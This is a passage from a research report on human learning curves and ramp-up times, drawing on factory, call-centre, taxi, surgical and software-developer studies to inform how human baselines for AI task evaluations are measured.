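The researchers refitted the model to 20 of the data sets, using only the first ten attempts in each sequence. The estimated spread in initial knowledge hardly changed, while the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. They also fitted short and long sequences separately where the data allowed. In one set of high-school geometry records, differences in learning rate would add up to as much as the differences in starting level after about six attempts in the short sequences, but only after more than 50 in the long ones.

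Lee and colleagues do not settle how much of the change comes from flattening curves, from how the software assigns practice, or from the difficulty of estimating a slope from a few answers. Every analysis so far has found differences in starting level, but not all have found that people learn at nearly equal rates. This supports recording what baseliners already know before timing them, but gives little reason to assume that their later curves will be parallel.

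### Situations that seldom recur

A learner's curve also depends on the work. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) defines experience as the set of situations a learner has mastered, and the learning level as the probability that the next situation belongs to that set.

If a support worker handles 20 equally likely kinds of request and masters each kind the first time it comes up, the expected share of kinds mastered after *t* requests is 1 − (1 − 1/20)^*t*. After 20 requests this is 64%, because some kinds have repeated and others have not come up yet. On average, each request teaches the worker 5% of the kinds not yet mastered, so the expected learning curve is exponential.

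Most real work has a few common situations and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose instead that the frequency of each kind of request falls with the square of its rank, so that the commonest makes up 61% of requests, the second 15%, the third 7%, and so on without end. Novikov's general formula adds up, over all kinds, the probability that a kind comes up next and has never come up before. This gives the share of requests that would still be new to the worker:

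| Requests handled | 20 | 80 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equally likely kinds | 36% | 1.7% | almost 0% |
| Long tail of rare kinds | 15% | 7.7% | 3.9% |

The worker with the long tail quickly meets the common kinds of request and is ahead after 20 requests, but is well behind after 80. From then on, that worker needs four times as many requests to halve the share that are unfamiliar, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Both workers learn in the same way, so their curves differ only because of the work they are given.

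The mathematics is the same as in the averaging effect. The chance that a particular kind of request is still unfamiliar falls exponentially, fast for common kinds and slowly for rare ones, so the sum over all kinds is a mixture of fast and slow curves. In a group average, the slowdown doesn't reflect how individuals learn, but here a single worker really does improve more and more slowly. Rosenbloom and Newell's chunking theory relies on a similar effect.

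The model can also include forgetting. If the worker masters an unfamiliar kind of request with probability 0.9 when it comes up and loses a familiar kind with probability 0.1, the learning level settles at 90%. An asymptote can therefore reflect a balance between learning and forgetting rather than a fixed limit on the worker's ability.

Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out transfer, interference and generalisation, because each situation is either mastered or not and has no effect on any other. This is a large omission for skilled work, where someone who has fixed a login fault in one system will usually have a head start on a similar fault in another. The model therefore probably overestimates how long rare situations remain difficult. The model also covers only what a worker can handle, not how long the work takes.

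Even so, the model weakens the common argument that the shape of a learning curve shows how people learn. Different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so a power law is poor evidence for chunking, stored answers or any other account of learning. It may only show that the work includes many kinds of case that each come up rarely.

### Choosing a curve for a human baseline

A few early trials are rarely enough to tell a power law from an exponential. The clerk who followed the power law without any waiting time took 60, 48 and 38.4 minutes on the first, second and fourth reports. An exponential with an asymptote of 34.8 minutes passes through the same three points, and the two curves differ by less than half a minute on the third report. But the power law predicts 24.6 minutes for the sixteenth report and 13.6 for the hundredth, while the exponential predicts 34.8 for both. A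 manager who planned a year's work from the first four reports could therefore misjudge the time per report by a factor of two and a half.

The best evidence on how well such predictions work over years comes from chess. Gaschler and colleagues fitted both curves to the first five years of ratings for 1,383 German players who had started young and competed for at least ten years, then predicted each player's later ratings. The exponential fitted the early years better for 88% of the players and predicted the later years better for 62%. A close fit to the early years did not guarantee accurate predictions. For players who started between the ages of six and nine, the exponential's typical error rose from 83 rating points in the fitted years to 198 in the later years, more than a fifth of the 894 points they gained on average over ten years. The power function's error in the later years was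 381 points. But for players who started at 18 to 20, the power function predicted slightly better, with an error of 75 points against 88.

Many of the youngest players improved faster after the first few years than at the beginning, which neither curve allows. They also played more tournament games each year, so part of the delay may come from measuring experience in years instead of games.

When one person repeats one task, an exponential is the better default for a human baseline, and a delayed exponential is better still if the record is long enough to estimate the delay. A power function remains reasonable when the task mixes common and rare situations. The safest way to choose is to fit each candidate curve to all but the last part of each person's record and keep the one that best predicts the remaining trials.

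Researchers should fit each person separately and summarise the results afterwards. Averaging first is suitable for estimating a group's total, such as how many hours ten recruits will need between them for their next report, but the resulting curve may describe none of the ten. The geometric mean, which METR uses to combine people's times, avoids the distortion only in the special case where the learners' asymptotes are zero. If that were true of the two learners in the table above, the geometric mean of their times would be an exponential with a rate of 0.275. Real tasks always take some minimum time, so the geometric mean also distorts their learning curves.

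Predictions a little beyond the last measured trial are usually safe, because the curves that fit the data still agree there. Far beyond it, predictions depend mostly on the assumed asymptote and on whether the person will find a better method. When a curve in Donner and Hardy's records had more than one piece, the first piece typically lasted about 125 exercises, or two to three months. A baseline that stops after a few weeks of practice could miss the change to the second piece.

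## How fast workers improve at repeated work

Laboratory subjects repeat one task under fixed conditions. Windscreen installers and call-centre agents also do the same kind of work hundreds of times, but cars and callers vary slightly, employers change the tools, and people who struggle tend to quit. All of this affects the learning curves that researchers draw from company records. The records are still valuable because they track paid work, often for a year or more.

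### Wright's law and the rate per doubling

In 1936, Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell as the total number built rose. The decline roughly followed the simplest form of the power law of practice, with a factory's total output in place of one person's trials. Economists call this pattern Wright's law:

*y* = *aQ*^(−*b*)

*Q* is the number of units built so far, *y* is the labour or cost per unit, and *a* is the cost of the first unit. Managers usually quote the progress ratio, 2^(−*b*), which is the share of the unit cost that remains after *Q* doubles. A factory with a progress ratio of 80% cuts its unit cost by 20% with every doubling.

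"Unit cost" can mean either the average labour per plane so far or the labour for each individual plane. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that Wright stated his rule for the first of these, the cumulative average. Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours and the progress ratio is 80%. If the ratio applies to the cumulative average, the first two planes average 80,000 hours, so the second takes 60,000. If it applies to each plane separately, the second takes 80,000. Anyone who uses a published rate has to know which definition it is based on.

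Rates vary widely between products. The consultancy Strategos cites Ghemawat's compilation of 97 academic studies, in which progress ratios mostly ran from 60% to 90% and averaged about 85%. These differences compound, so after a hundredfold increase in total output, a product's unit cost falls to about half its original level with a ratio of 90%, about a third with 85%, and about 3% with 60%. Argote and Dennis Epple, in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (1990), report that some organisations improve little or not at all. Their explanations for the variation include forgetting, staff turnover, economies of scale, and knowledge gained from other products and firms.

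A factory's costs can fall even if its workers don't improve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright deliberately avoided calling his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) argue that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investments at the start of production, when firms train staff, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running. Investment doesn't explain all of it, though. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, report that output per hour of work at the Horndal iron works in Sweden rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment.

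### Following individual workers

Measuring how much the workers themselves improve requires output records for each person. *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses such records from Safelite, an American company whose installers usually drove to a customer and fitted a new windscreen alone. The main analysis covers 1,225 installers whose monthly output was recorded from the day they joined.

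Windscreen installers' daily output was 53% higher after a year than at the start. Shaw and Lazear compared each installer with the same person in earlier months, so the departure of weak performers does not inflate the figure. Comparing newer installers with longer-serving ones would have made the early learning curve look more than 50% steeper. Under hourly pay, installers who left within six months had fitted 37% fewer windscreens in their first month than those who stayed, and the leavers improved more slowly.

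During the study, Safelite moved its installers from hourly pay to a piece rate per windscreen. Newcomers' output rose by 62% over their first year under hourly pay and by 37% under the piece rate, where they started at a higher level. Installers who switched became 18% more productive on average, although the change in pay taught them no new skills. Some of the first-year gain under hourly pay may therefore come from growing effort rather than learning.

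Output also peaked in the second year and then declined, eventually falling from 2.9 to 2 windscreens a day for installers on the piece rate and from 2.2 to 1.6 for those on hourly pay. Shaw and Lazear think boredom is a more likely cause than fading skill. Power-law and exponential learning curves don't include such a decline, so a curve fitted to an installer's first year would predict the fifth year badly.

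Shaw and Lazear expect learning to take longer in jobs more complex than fitting windscreens. Weiss found a similarly short learning curve among newly hired production workers, who improved a great deal in their first few months but not noticeably after six months.

In *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles*, De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben (2016) followed 284 new agents at a Dutch telephone company's call centre over 127 weeks. The agents answered customers' questions and complaints, and the researchers measured how long each call took, including the time spent logging it. Agents worked 48% faster after six months than in their first month, and 64% faster after a year. Speed here means calls per unit of time, so a 64% gain means the average call took about 39% less time.

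The call centre trained the agents for about three weeks before measurement began, so the 64% excludes any improvement from that classroom training. There was also some evidence that customer satisfaction fell as agents got faster, though the researchers judged that the gain in speed outweighed the loss.

Recruits learned much faster alongside experienced colleagues. Managers assigned them to whichever teams had vacancies, so whether a newcomer joined an experienced team was close to chance. De Grip and colleagues estimate that recruits needed 160 working hours of on-the-job learning to become proficient in less experienced teams, against 102 in more experienced ones. Equally able people can therefore have different learning curves depending on their team.

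### A newcomer with an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 workers who gave technical support by text chat to small businesses that used one company's software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers spent most of that time diagnosing the problem. Between 2020 and 2021 the company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, but the workers decided what to send. The researchers measured how many problems each worker resolved per hour.

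New agents began at about 1.8 resolutions an hour. Those who never received the assistant reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a gain of nearly 40%. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months, six to eight months sooner, and passed 3 after five months.

Agents who eventually received the assistant were resolving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 among those who never received it. But agents who received it in their fifth month had until then improved at the same pace as the unaided group, and afterwards their output rose along the same path as that of people who had used it from the beginning. After adjusting for differences between agents and for time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 15%. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing.

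The assistant's developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so newcomers who followed its suggestions were relying on other people's experience. Software failures let the researchers test whether newcomers also learned from the suggestions. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it for some time still finished chats faster than they had before they received it. The benefit was small if the failure came a month after they got the assistant and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This is good evidence that agents kept some of the gain, but failures were rare, so the size of the lasting gain is uncertain.

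Two topics, payroll and account access, made up half of all chats, and 16 topics made up more than 90%. The assistant shortened payroll and account access chats by about 10% and chats on moderately rare topics by 14%, probably because agents had less practice with the rarer topics.

These figures come from one company and from an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Results elsewhere can differ. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, AI help for customer-service staff seems to have improved customers' experience more than their chances of having their problems resolved.

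### Two crews on one assembly line

The software failures made it possible to distinguish what agents had learned from what the assistant supplied. Levitt and colleagues found a similar opportunity in a car factory, where a second crew joined the line seven weeks after the first.

The factory had just redesigned its car and reorganised production around teams, so almost everything was new. Software on the line recorded every defect in about 190,000 cars over the production year. The average car had about 70 defects in the first weeks. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Defects per car fell by 18.8% each time the total number of cars built doubled, which is close to Ghemawat's average for costs. Independent inspections of finished cars also showed a drop of about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, so workers had not simply become less willing to report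 problems.

The new workers had only watched the original crew for a week, but they made slightly fewer defects than the original crew from the outset, and over the year their defect rate averaged 5 to 10% lower. This suggests that the original crew's improvement came mainly from better tools, redesigned workstations and clearer procedures, which the new crew shared because it used the same line. If the improvement had come mainly from individual workers' skill, the new crew should have begun at around 70 defects and repeated the original crew's learning curve.

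Levitt and colleagues concede that the original crew might have passed on everything it knew during that week. That would explain why the new crew matched the original one, but not why it did better. However, the original crew's defects rose by about 15% while the new crew was starting up, perhaps because managers moved resources to help the new crew. This rise makes the new crew's first weeks look better by comparison, but it can't explain a gap that lasted much longer.

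Two other findings suggest that the improvements came mostly from the factory rather than from individual workers' skills. Nearly two thirds of the stations in the worst fifth for defects on one shift were also in the worst fifth on the other shift that week, although different people worked there. A department with 10% more absences had only about 1.5% more defects.

A routine at the factory may explain how this happened. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers visited each team and fixed whatever they could at reasonable cost. If a worker found that a part was hard to align, an engineer might change the tool that held it, and then nobody on either shift had to know about the problem. An AI agent that remembers nothing between tasks would benefit from such a change as much as a new employee would.

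The improvements did not carry over fully to new products. The second version of the car started with many more defects than the first version had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. A third version still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as the others. Its launch also raised defects in the first version, the one most similar to it, by almost 30%. The crews and the line were the same, so much of the improvement must have been specific to the version the factory was already building.

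Most work probably differs from work in this factory. An assembly line breaks work into hundreds of fixed steps, and an engineer can improve a step for everyone at once. New agents at the Dutch call centre had the same software as their experienced colleagues but still needed months to catch up with them. Much of the skill of talking to customers stays with the individual worker unless the employer finds a way to record it, as the developers of the chat assistant partly did.

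### How experience is lost

Wright's law counts every unit ever built, so it implies that a factory never loses experience. Levitt and colleagues tested this by letting the stock of experience shrink a little each week:

*E*(*t*) = δ[*E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)]

*E*(*t*) is the factory's experience at the start of week *t*, *q* is the number of cars it built in a week, and δ is the share of its experience that it retains from one week to the next. The estimated weekly loss is between 3.5% and 7%. At those rates, an eight-week break would leave the factory with between 55% and 75% of its experience, and defects would be 9 to 24% higher when work resumed. These numbers are rough, because the factory never took such a break and allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit. But defects were higher on Mondays than on any other weekday, as one would expect if the factory lost some experience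 even over a weekend.

The formula also implies that a factory can lose experience while it is still producing. If it builds the same number of cars every week and loses 3.5% of its experience each week, its stock of experience levels off at about 28 weeks' worth of output, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. If the factory then halves its output, the stock eventually halves too, and defects rise by about 23%, even if nobody leaves.

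Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines the labour that went into the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built from the late 1960s. The hours per plane fell at first, as Wright's law predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Wright's law can't explain the rise, because it depends only on the total number of planes built, which never falls. Benkard's data supported a model in which experience fades with time and carries over only partly from one version of the plane to the next. Both effects probably contributed to the rise, since Lockheed introduced a new version during the years of low production.

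Staff turnover also loses experience, and the harm depends on how much of that experience is held by individual workers. In the car factory, a largely new crew did no harm after the first few weeks. The loss is greater in a call centre. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of agents leave each year and that replacing each one costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000. If agents left at that rate regardless of how long they had been there, about a third of the staff at any time would have less than eight months' experience, which is roughly how long an unaided newcomer in their study needed to reach 2.5 resolutions an hour. With that much turnover, the centre's average speed could stay flat for years even while every agent was improving.

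### Rates by type of work

| Work | What improved | Unit of experience | Period | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting windscreens (Shaw and Lazear) | Windscreens per day | Months in the job | 1 year | 53% more |
| Telephone support (De Grip and colleagues) | Calls per unit of time | Weeks in the job | 1 year | 64% more |
| Chat support, unaided (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Problems resolved per hour | Months in the job | 8–10 months | About 40% more |
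| Chat support with AI assistant (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Problems resolved per hour | Months in the job | 2 months | About 40% more |
| Car assembly, whole factory (Levitt and colleagues) | Defects per car | Cars built | 8 weeks | About 70% fewer |
| Products in 97 studies (Strategos) | Cost per unit | Total output | Each doubling | 10–40% less, about 15% on average |

Averaging these rates would not give a meaningful figure for how fast people learn at work, because the rows measure different things. A person who works faster may not make fewer mistakes, and a factory's cost per unit includes machines and materials as well as labour.

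Months in the job are also not directly comparable, because the Dutch agents' calls took five or six minutes each and the chats took about 40 minutes.

Converting everything to a rate per doubling does not solve the problem, because the rate depends on the length of the period counted as the first unit. A 53% rise in daily output cuts the time per windscreen by about 35%. If the first unit is a month, the year contains about 3.6 doublings, and the time per windscreen falls by about 11% with each doubling. If it is a day, the year contains about eight doublings and the rate drops to about 5%, assuming that installers were no slower on their first day than in the rest of that month. They were almost certainly slower, but monthly records cannot show by how much.

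The workers' starting points also differ. The call centre measured its agents after three weeks of training, Safelite's installers may have fitted windscreens for other companies before, and the car factory began with a new design and a new way of working. Testing whether an AI agent improves at chat support as quickly as people do requires figures from chat-support staff, counted per chat and from a comparable starting point, rather than the factories' 15% per doubling.

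## How long newcomers take when the work depends on local knowledge

A windscreen installer who moves to another town can probably do much the same work there from the first week. In jobs that depend more on local knowledge, even a skilled newcomer may be slow for a long time. To separate general skill from local knowledge, researchers look for people who work in several places at about the same time. Someone who changes employer also gets older and more practised, which makes it hard to tell how much experience carried over.

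### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) tests whether heart surgeons, who train for up to seven years after medical school, carry their skill from one hospital to another. It studies coronary bypass surgery, in which the surgeon grafts a piece of vein or artery around a blockage in a vessel that supplies the heart. The data cover every bypass in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals.

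The researchers compared in-hospital deaths with the number of operations each patient's surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere and adjusting for how ill the patient had been beforehand. Eighteen more operations at the same hospital were associated with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower, about a fifth of the typical predicted risk of 1.8%. Ten more operations at other hospitals were associated with a drop of only 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Per operation, the drop was more than ten times as large for local experience. The estimate for other hospitals is imprecise, but if experience counted equally everywhere, chance would produce such a wide gap only about 3% of the time.

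Familiarity with the local team is one possible reason. Anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually work for a single hospital, and a practised surgical team can get through an operation with very little talking. But a busy surgeon also brings in a lot of money and may get the best staff, which would lower the death rate even if the surgeon had learned nothing. Huckman and Pisano therefore added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence. The benefit of local experience shrank by about a fifth but remained. The evidence that local experience helps more than outside experience became weaker, since a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time if both helped equally. A surgeon who operates more at a hospital usually has a larger share of its operations too, so these data can't fully separate familiarity from influence.

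The study also doesn't show how long a surgeon needs to get used to a hospital. Some surgeons may have suited a particular team from the first day, and Huckman and Pisano acknowledge they cannot distinguish this from learning to work together. They also counted only the previous quarter's operations, so the benefit could come from staying in practice at a hospital the surgeon already knew well.

### Taxi drivers and neighbourhoods

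Taxi records show how quickly newcomers improve. *Learning by Driving* (Haggag, McManus and Paci, 2017) used data on all 171 million yellow-cab rides in New York in 2009 to compare 1,771 drivers who first appeared in the data in April or later with 4,522 who had been working since January. Yellow cabs could pick up only people who hailed them in the street or queued at places such as airports, so a driver's income depended mostly on finding the next passenger.

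Passengers choose where a ride ends, so drivers do not choose their destinations. New and experienced drivers working at the same hour ended up in equally profitable places, which supports treating the destinations as close to random. The researchers compared drivers who were in the same neighbourhood at the same time, using their fares in the hour after the third drop-off of a shift.

After adjustment for time and place, a new driver earned on average 7% more per hour by the hundredth shift than on the first, and most of the gain came within about 40 shifts. Without the adjustment, the gain appeared to be 23%. Fleets often give the best shifts to drivers with the most seniority, so newcomers began with worse hours and moved to better ones later. Employers who compare newcomers' raw output with that of established staff also risk overstating the effect of experience.

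The newcomers' disadvantage was larger in difficult places. After dropping off a passenger in the hardest quarter of situations, where even experienced drivers earned little, drivers on their first shift earned 14% less than experienced ones, compared with 2% less in the easiest quarter. They improved fastest in the difficult places but still needed about 67 shifts to catch up there.

Haggag and colleagues also divided the city into 220 neighbourhoods and counted each new driver's earlier drop-offs in each one. They estimated that a driver with 100 earlier drop-offs in a neighbourhood spent about 7% less time looking for the next passenger there than a driver with none. Experience elsewhere, even in nearby neighbourhoods, made no measurable difference to search time.

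Hourly earnings, however, rose with both local and outside experience. General skill, such as planning a shift well, may be part of the reason. But an hour usually includes several rides, and drivers often start their later searches for passengers in other neighbourhoods, where their "outside" experience is local knowledge.

### The cost of a ramp-up

Haggag and colleagues calculated that inexperience cost each new driver $344 in fares over the first 100 shifts. That is about 1.4% of the total, or slightly less than one and a half shifts' fares. The same calculation works for any job. The ramp-up cost is the shortfall from full productivity, added up over time:

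*C* = ∫ [1 − *P*(*t*)] d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the newcomer's output at time *t* as a share of a fully productive worker's output, and the integral runs from the first day until the newcomer catches up. *C* is measured in time, so a value of two months means that the employer has lost as much work as a fully productive person would do in two months.

If a newcomer's output rises in a straight line from a starting share *P*₀ to 100% over a period *T*, the lost work is (1 − *P*₀)*T*/2. A rise from 25% to 100% over six months therefore loses 0.75 × 6/2 = 2.25 months of work. If output approaches 100% exponentially, the loss is (1 − *P*₀)τ, where the time constant τ is the time the remaining gap takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. Starting from 25% with a time constant of two months, the loss is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 months.

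| Months since joining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rise | 25% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 75% | 100% | 2.25 months |
| Exponential rise | 25% | 55% | 72% | 83% | 90% | 96% | 1.5 months |

A manager would probably describe both newcomers as taking about six months to become productive, yet one costs 50% more than the other. Time to full productivity is therefore a poor guide to cost unless we also know the shape of the learning curve.

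The formula also needs a definition of full productivity. If full productivity means the asymptote of the learning curve, and a newcomer follows the power law of practice with a typical exponent, the calculated cost grows without limit because the gap between current and full productivity closes too slowly for the sum to converge. Employers can avoid this by ending the sum when the newcomer reaches a fixed standard, such as the output of a typical colleague.

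Newcomers also take up colleagues' time. A mentor who spends a fifth of each week on a newcomer for three months gives up another 0.6 months of work. In the worst case, a newcomer may at first take up more of colleagues' time than their own work is worth. *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* (Zhou and Mockus, 2014) retells the best-known example, in which Fred Brooks added programmers to a late project at IBM and later concluded that they had delayed it further.

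### Measured output of new software developers

Few studies of software developers report enough data to calculate this. The most detailed measurements come from Microsoft. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, analysed code-change records from 2009 to early 2014 in eight product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure. In one group, new hires made up 49% of the developers.

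The researchers recorded when each new hire first submitted a change to the main version of the product. They counted how long the new hire took to match the median established developer in the same group in submissions, lines of code changed and files changed. For confidentiality, they published durations only as percentages of the longest one.

| Measure of output | Median time to match established developers, as a share of the longest |
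|---|---|
| Submissions | 32–45% |
| Lines changed | 45–81% |
| Files changed | 68–100% |

Across the eight product groups, new hires soon submitted changes as often as their colleagues, but took much longer to change as many files. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that changing several files at once requires a broader understanding of the task.

Earlier professional experience didn't shorten the ramp-up. Developers who joined with more than three years' experience took about 20% longer to make their first submission than those who came straight from university or had little experience. They also took 22% longer to match established colleagues in the number of files changed. These measures don't adjust for difficulty, and experienced recruits may have received harder assignments, so experience itself may not have slowed them down. Still, general skill seems to be a poor substitute for knowing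 the product.

In most groups, how soon new hires made their first submission had little relation to how long they then took to catch up with established colleagues. A first submission can be a small repair that needs little knowledge of the product.

In a second paper with the same main title, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) found that former interns, and recruits who worked close to the core development team, did better than other new hires at first. Their advantage shrank during the ramp-up but did not disappear. The former interns had already practiced at the company, but Microsoft may also have hired back only its best interns.

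Submission counts are a crude measure of output. Zhou and Mockus point out that some developers submit code only after testing it completely, while others submit it in many small steps, so equal counts can represent very different amounts of work. The counts also exclude the time new hires spend reviewing code, investigating faults and attending training.

Estimates of ramp-up time depend even more on the standard newcomers must reach than on how their progress is measured. Zhou and Mockus report that developers in their earlier study took three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. The Microsoft researchers say that new hires often need weeks or months to match established colleagues. Both can be right, because a developer can produce a typical amount of code long before anyone would trust them with the parts that the rest of the project depends on.

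Many newcomers never get that far. Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani (2026), in *Do Good, Stay Longer?*, examined 92,721 contributors to 375 open-source projects and found that most newcomers became inactive after their first contributions. Projects with a social mission kept contributors at 2.2 times the rate of conventional ones. As at Safelite, figures based only on those who stay would not describe everyone who joined.

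### What newcomers and managers report

Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed Microsoft developers who had joined 6 to 13 months earlier, and 411 of 1,189 replied. Of these, 267 thought poor documentation had delayed their first submission, 63 saw no effect or didn't know, and 75 thought it had made the first submission come sooner. That last answer is odd, and some respondents may have misread the question. Respondents in most product groups also thought that asking questions early and having a mentor shortened the ramp-up.

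These answers describe what people believe slowed them down or helped them, and nobody checked the answers against the respondents' records. In *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024), software professionals mainly judged onboarding by whether they could understand the code and felt productive after some time, though one manager complained that the process had taken too long. Someone can feel productive well before or after their output matches that of colleagues.

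Interviews and observation give more detail about how newcomers learn, but not about how fast. Sim and Holt (1998), in *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, interviewed four recently hired developers at a large software company and identified seven patterns in how they settled in. Begel and Simon (2008), in *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*, spent two months shadowing developers in their first six months at Microsoft. Many of the newcomers' difficulties came from unfamiliarity with corporate life, which university programming courses do little to prevent.

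Almost none of this evidence is controlled. The Microsoft studies compare people who happened to have different backgrounds, locations or mentors, and managers may have placed the most promising recruits where they would get the best help. The Dutch call centre offers a better comparison, because recruits joined whichever team had a vacancy. Zhou and Mockus explain that controlled evidence is scarce in software mainly because experiments on large industrial systems cost too much. They also warn that small experiments seldom answer questions about real projects, and that relationships found in one project often change in another.

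### What a newcomer has to learn

New developers have to learn which part of the code does what and which parts depend on each other. Volunteers and developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, need this knowledge to sort incoming bug reports by product. Mozilla had more than 85 interdependent products, so a fault that a user noticed in Firefox could lie in a component that several products shared. Zhou and Mockus report that non-developers chose the wrong product 29% of the time and developers 18% of the time.

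A team can write down much of the layout, and a newcomer can work out some of it by reading the code, but the written description is hard to keep correct. New hires at Microsoft complained that documents were scattered, in different formats and sometimes out of date. A professional quoted in *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* suspected that nobody had the job of updating them.

Newcomers also learn unwritten standards, such as how thoroughly to test a change or how large a change a reviewer will accept. Zhou and Mockus call these micro-practices and say that projects usually document them incorrectly or not at all, so people learn them by doing the work. A team can turn some of them into explicit rules or automatic checks. It is harder to write down how to judge when a rule doesn't apply, although past reviews contain many examples.

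Records can reveal some of these habits, but a method that works in one project may work poorly in another. Zhou and Mockus describe a program that used past bug reports to estimate whether someone had chosen the wrong product. It worked for Gnome, a desktop system for Linux, but not well for Mozilla. They suspect this is because volunteers did more of the sorting at Mozilla.

Newcomers also have to learn whom to ask. DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time* summarises a Google survey of its own developers, which found that the three biggest obstacles to ramping up were learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding people with the right expertise. An experienced recruit may already know the technology, but will not know at first who understands the billing code. A company can publish a directory of experts, but it goes out of date when people change jobs. It is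 also less likely to list who answers quickly or who remembers how a system failed three years ago.

The reasons for past decisions are the easiest knowledge to lose. Code shows what its author chose but usually not the alternatives the author rejected. Suppose a program waits two seconds before it contacts a supplier's server because the supplier blocks customers who connect too quickly. A newcomer who doesn't know this might remove the delay to make the program faster. The original developer could have explained the delay in a one-line comment. Once that developer leaves, the team may have to rediscover the reason by causing the fault again.

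Taxi drivers' local knowledge is much easier to record than a surgical team's. Haggag and colleagues calculated average earnings for each neighbourhood in each of the 168 hours of the week to grade how difficult each situation was. Such a table could have nearly 37,000 entries and would contain much of what new drivers learn in their first weeks. Software that predicts demand and suggests routes to drivers with empty cabs relies on the same kind of data. A surgical team's knowledge is harder to transfer this way because it includes how particular people move and respond to one another, and they probably learn this mainly by practising together.

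### Whether AI tools shorten the ramp-up

The best measured case is still the chat-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. New support workers who used it reached 2.5 resolved problems an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

If full productivity is 2.5 an hour and output rises in a straight line from 1.8, recruits lose about 1.3 months of work during ramp-up without the assistant and 0.3 months with it. The saving of one month per recruit is only approximate, because the company did not assign the assistant at random. The loss also depends on what counts as full productivity. Agents with the assistant passed 3 an hour after five months, and if that is the standard for them, they lose about 0.8 months. The higher standard makes their loss larger, even though they produce more than the unaided agents throughout.

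Measurements of software developers' ramp-up from before AI coding assistants became common are of little help now. Microsoft's records end in early 2014, when people wrote the code themselves and matching colleagues on submissions, lines and files was a reasonable sign of learning. A newcomer with a coding assistant might reach the median number of lines within days and still not know why the program waits two seconds before it contacts the supplier. Tests of whether these tools shorten the ramp-up therefore need to measure something that depends on context, such as how often a newcomer's changes cause faults elsewhere or how much correction reviewers ask for.

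## How much faster insiders are than fresh baseliners

Studies of ramp-up follow newcomers over time, but they seldom give a newcomer and an established colleague the same work. METR has done so on a small scale. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of issues (reports of a fault or requests for a change) from a program METR uses for its own data analysis. One of them was the crash that took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81.

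### The same issues with and without context

The researchers collected five recent issues and split one in two because it described unrelated work, which made six tasks. Unlike many benchmarks, the set was not limited to issues that an automatic test could check. The program's maintainers resolved the issues as part of their jobs and recorded how long each took. METR also had contractors from its baseline pool attempt the work, and four of the six tasks have a contractor's time.

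Reviewers graded the solutions by hand, as they would in a code review. A solution scored 1 if the team could adopt it unchanged, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash when saving a plot | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16 | 76 |
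| Change to a statistical resampling step | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Half of the split issue | 5 | 69 | 1 | 14 | 64 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 19 | 88 |

Maintainers were therefore about 5 to 18 times as fast. Adding the comments was the simplest job for a maintainer, who already knew what the ten files did. The contractor spent an hour and a half on it and still left small flaws. The resampling issue consisted of a title and one sentence, which was enough for someone who had worked on that part of the program.

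There are only four pairs, all from one program, with a single contractor time for each issue. The contractor on the third issue worked on a slightly different version of it. The 113-minute solution was not ready to adopt, so finishing it properly would have taken longer. Under METR's usual rule for human baselines, the attempt would probably have counted as a failure.

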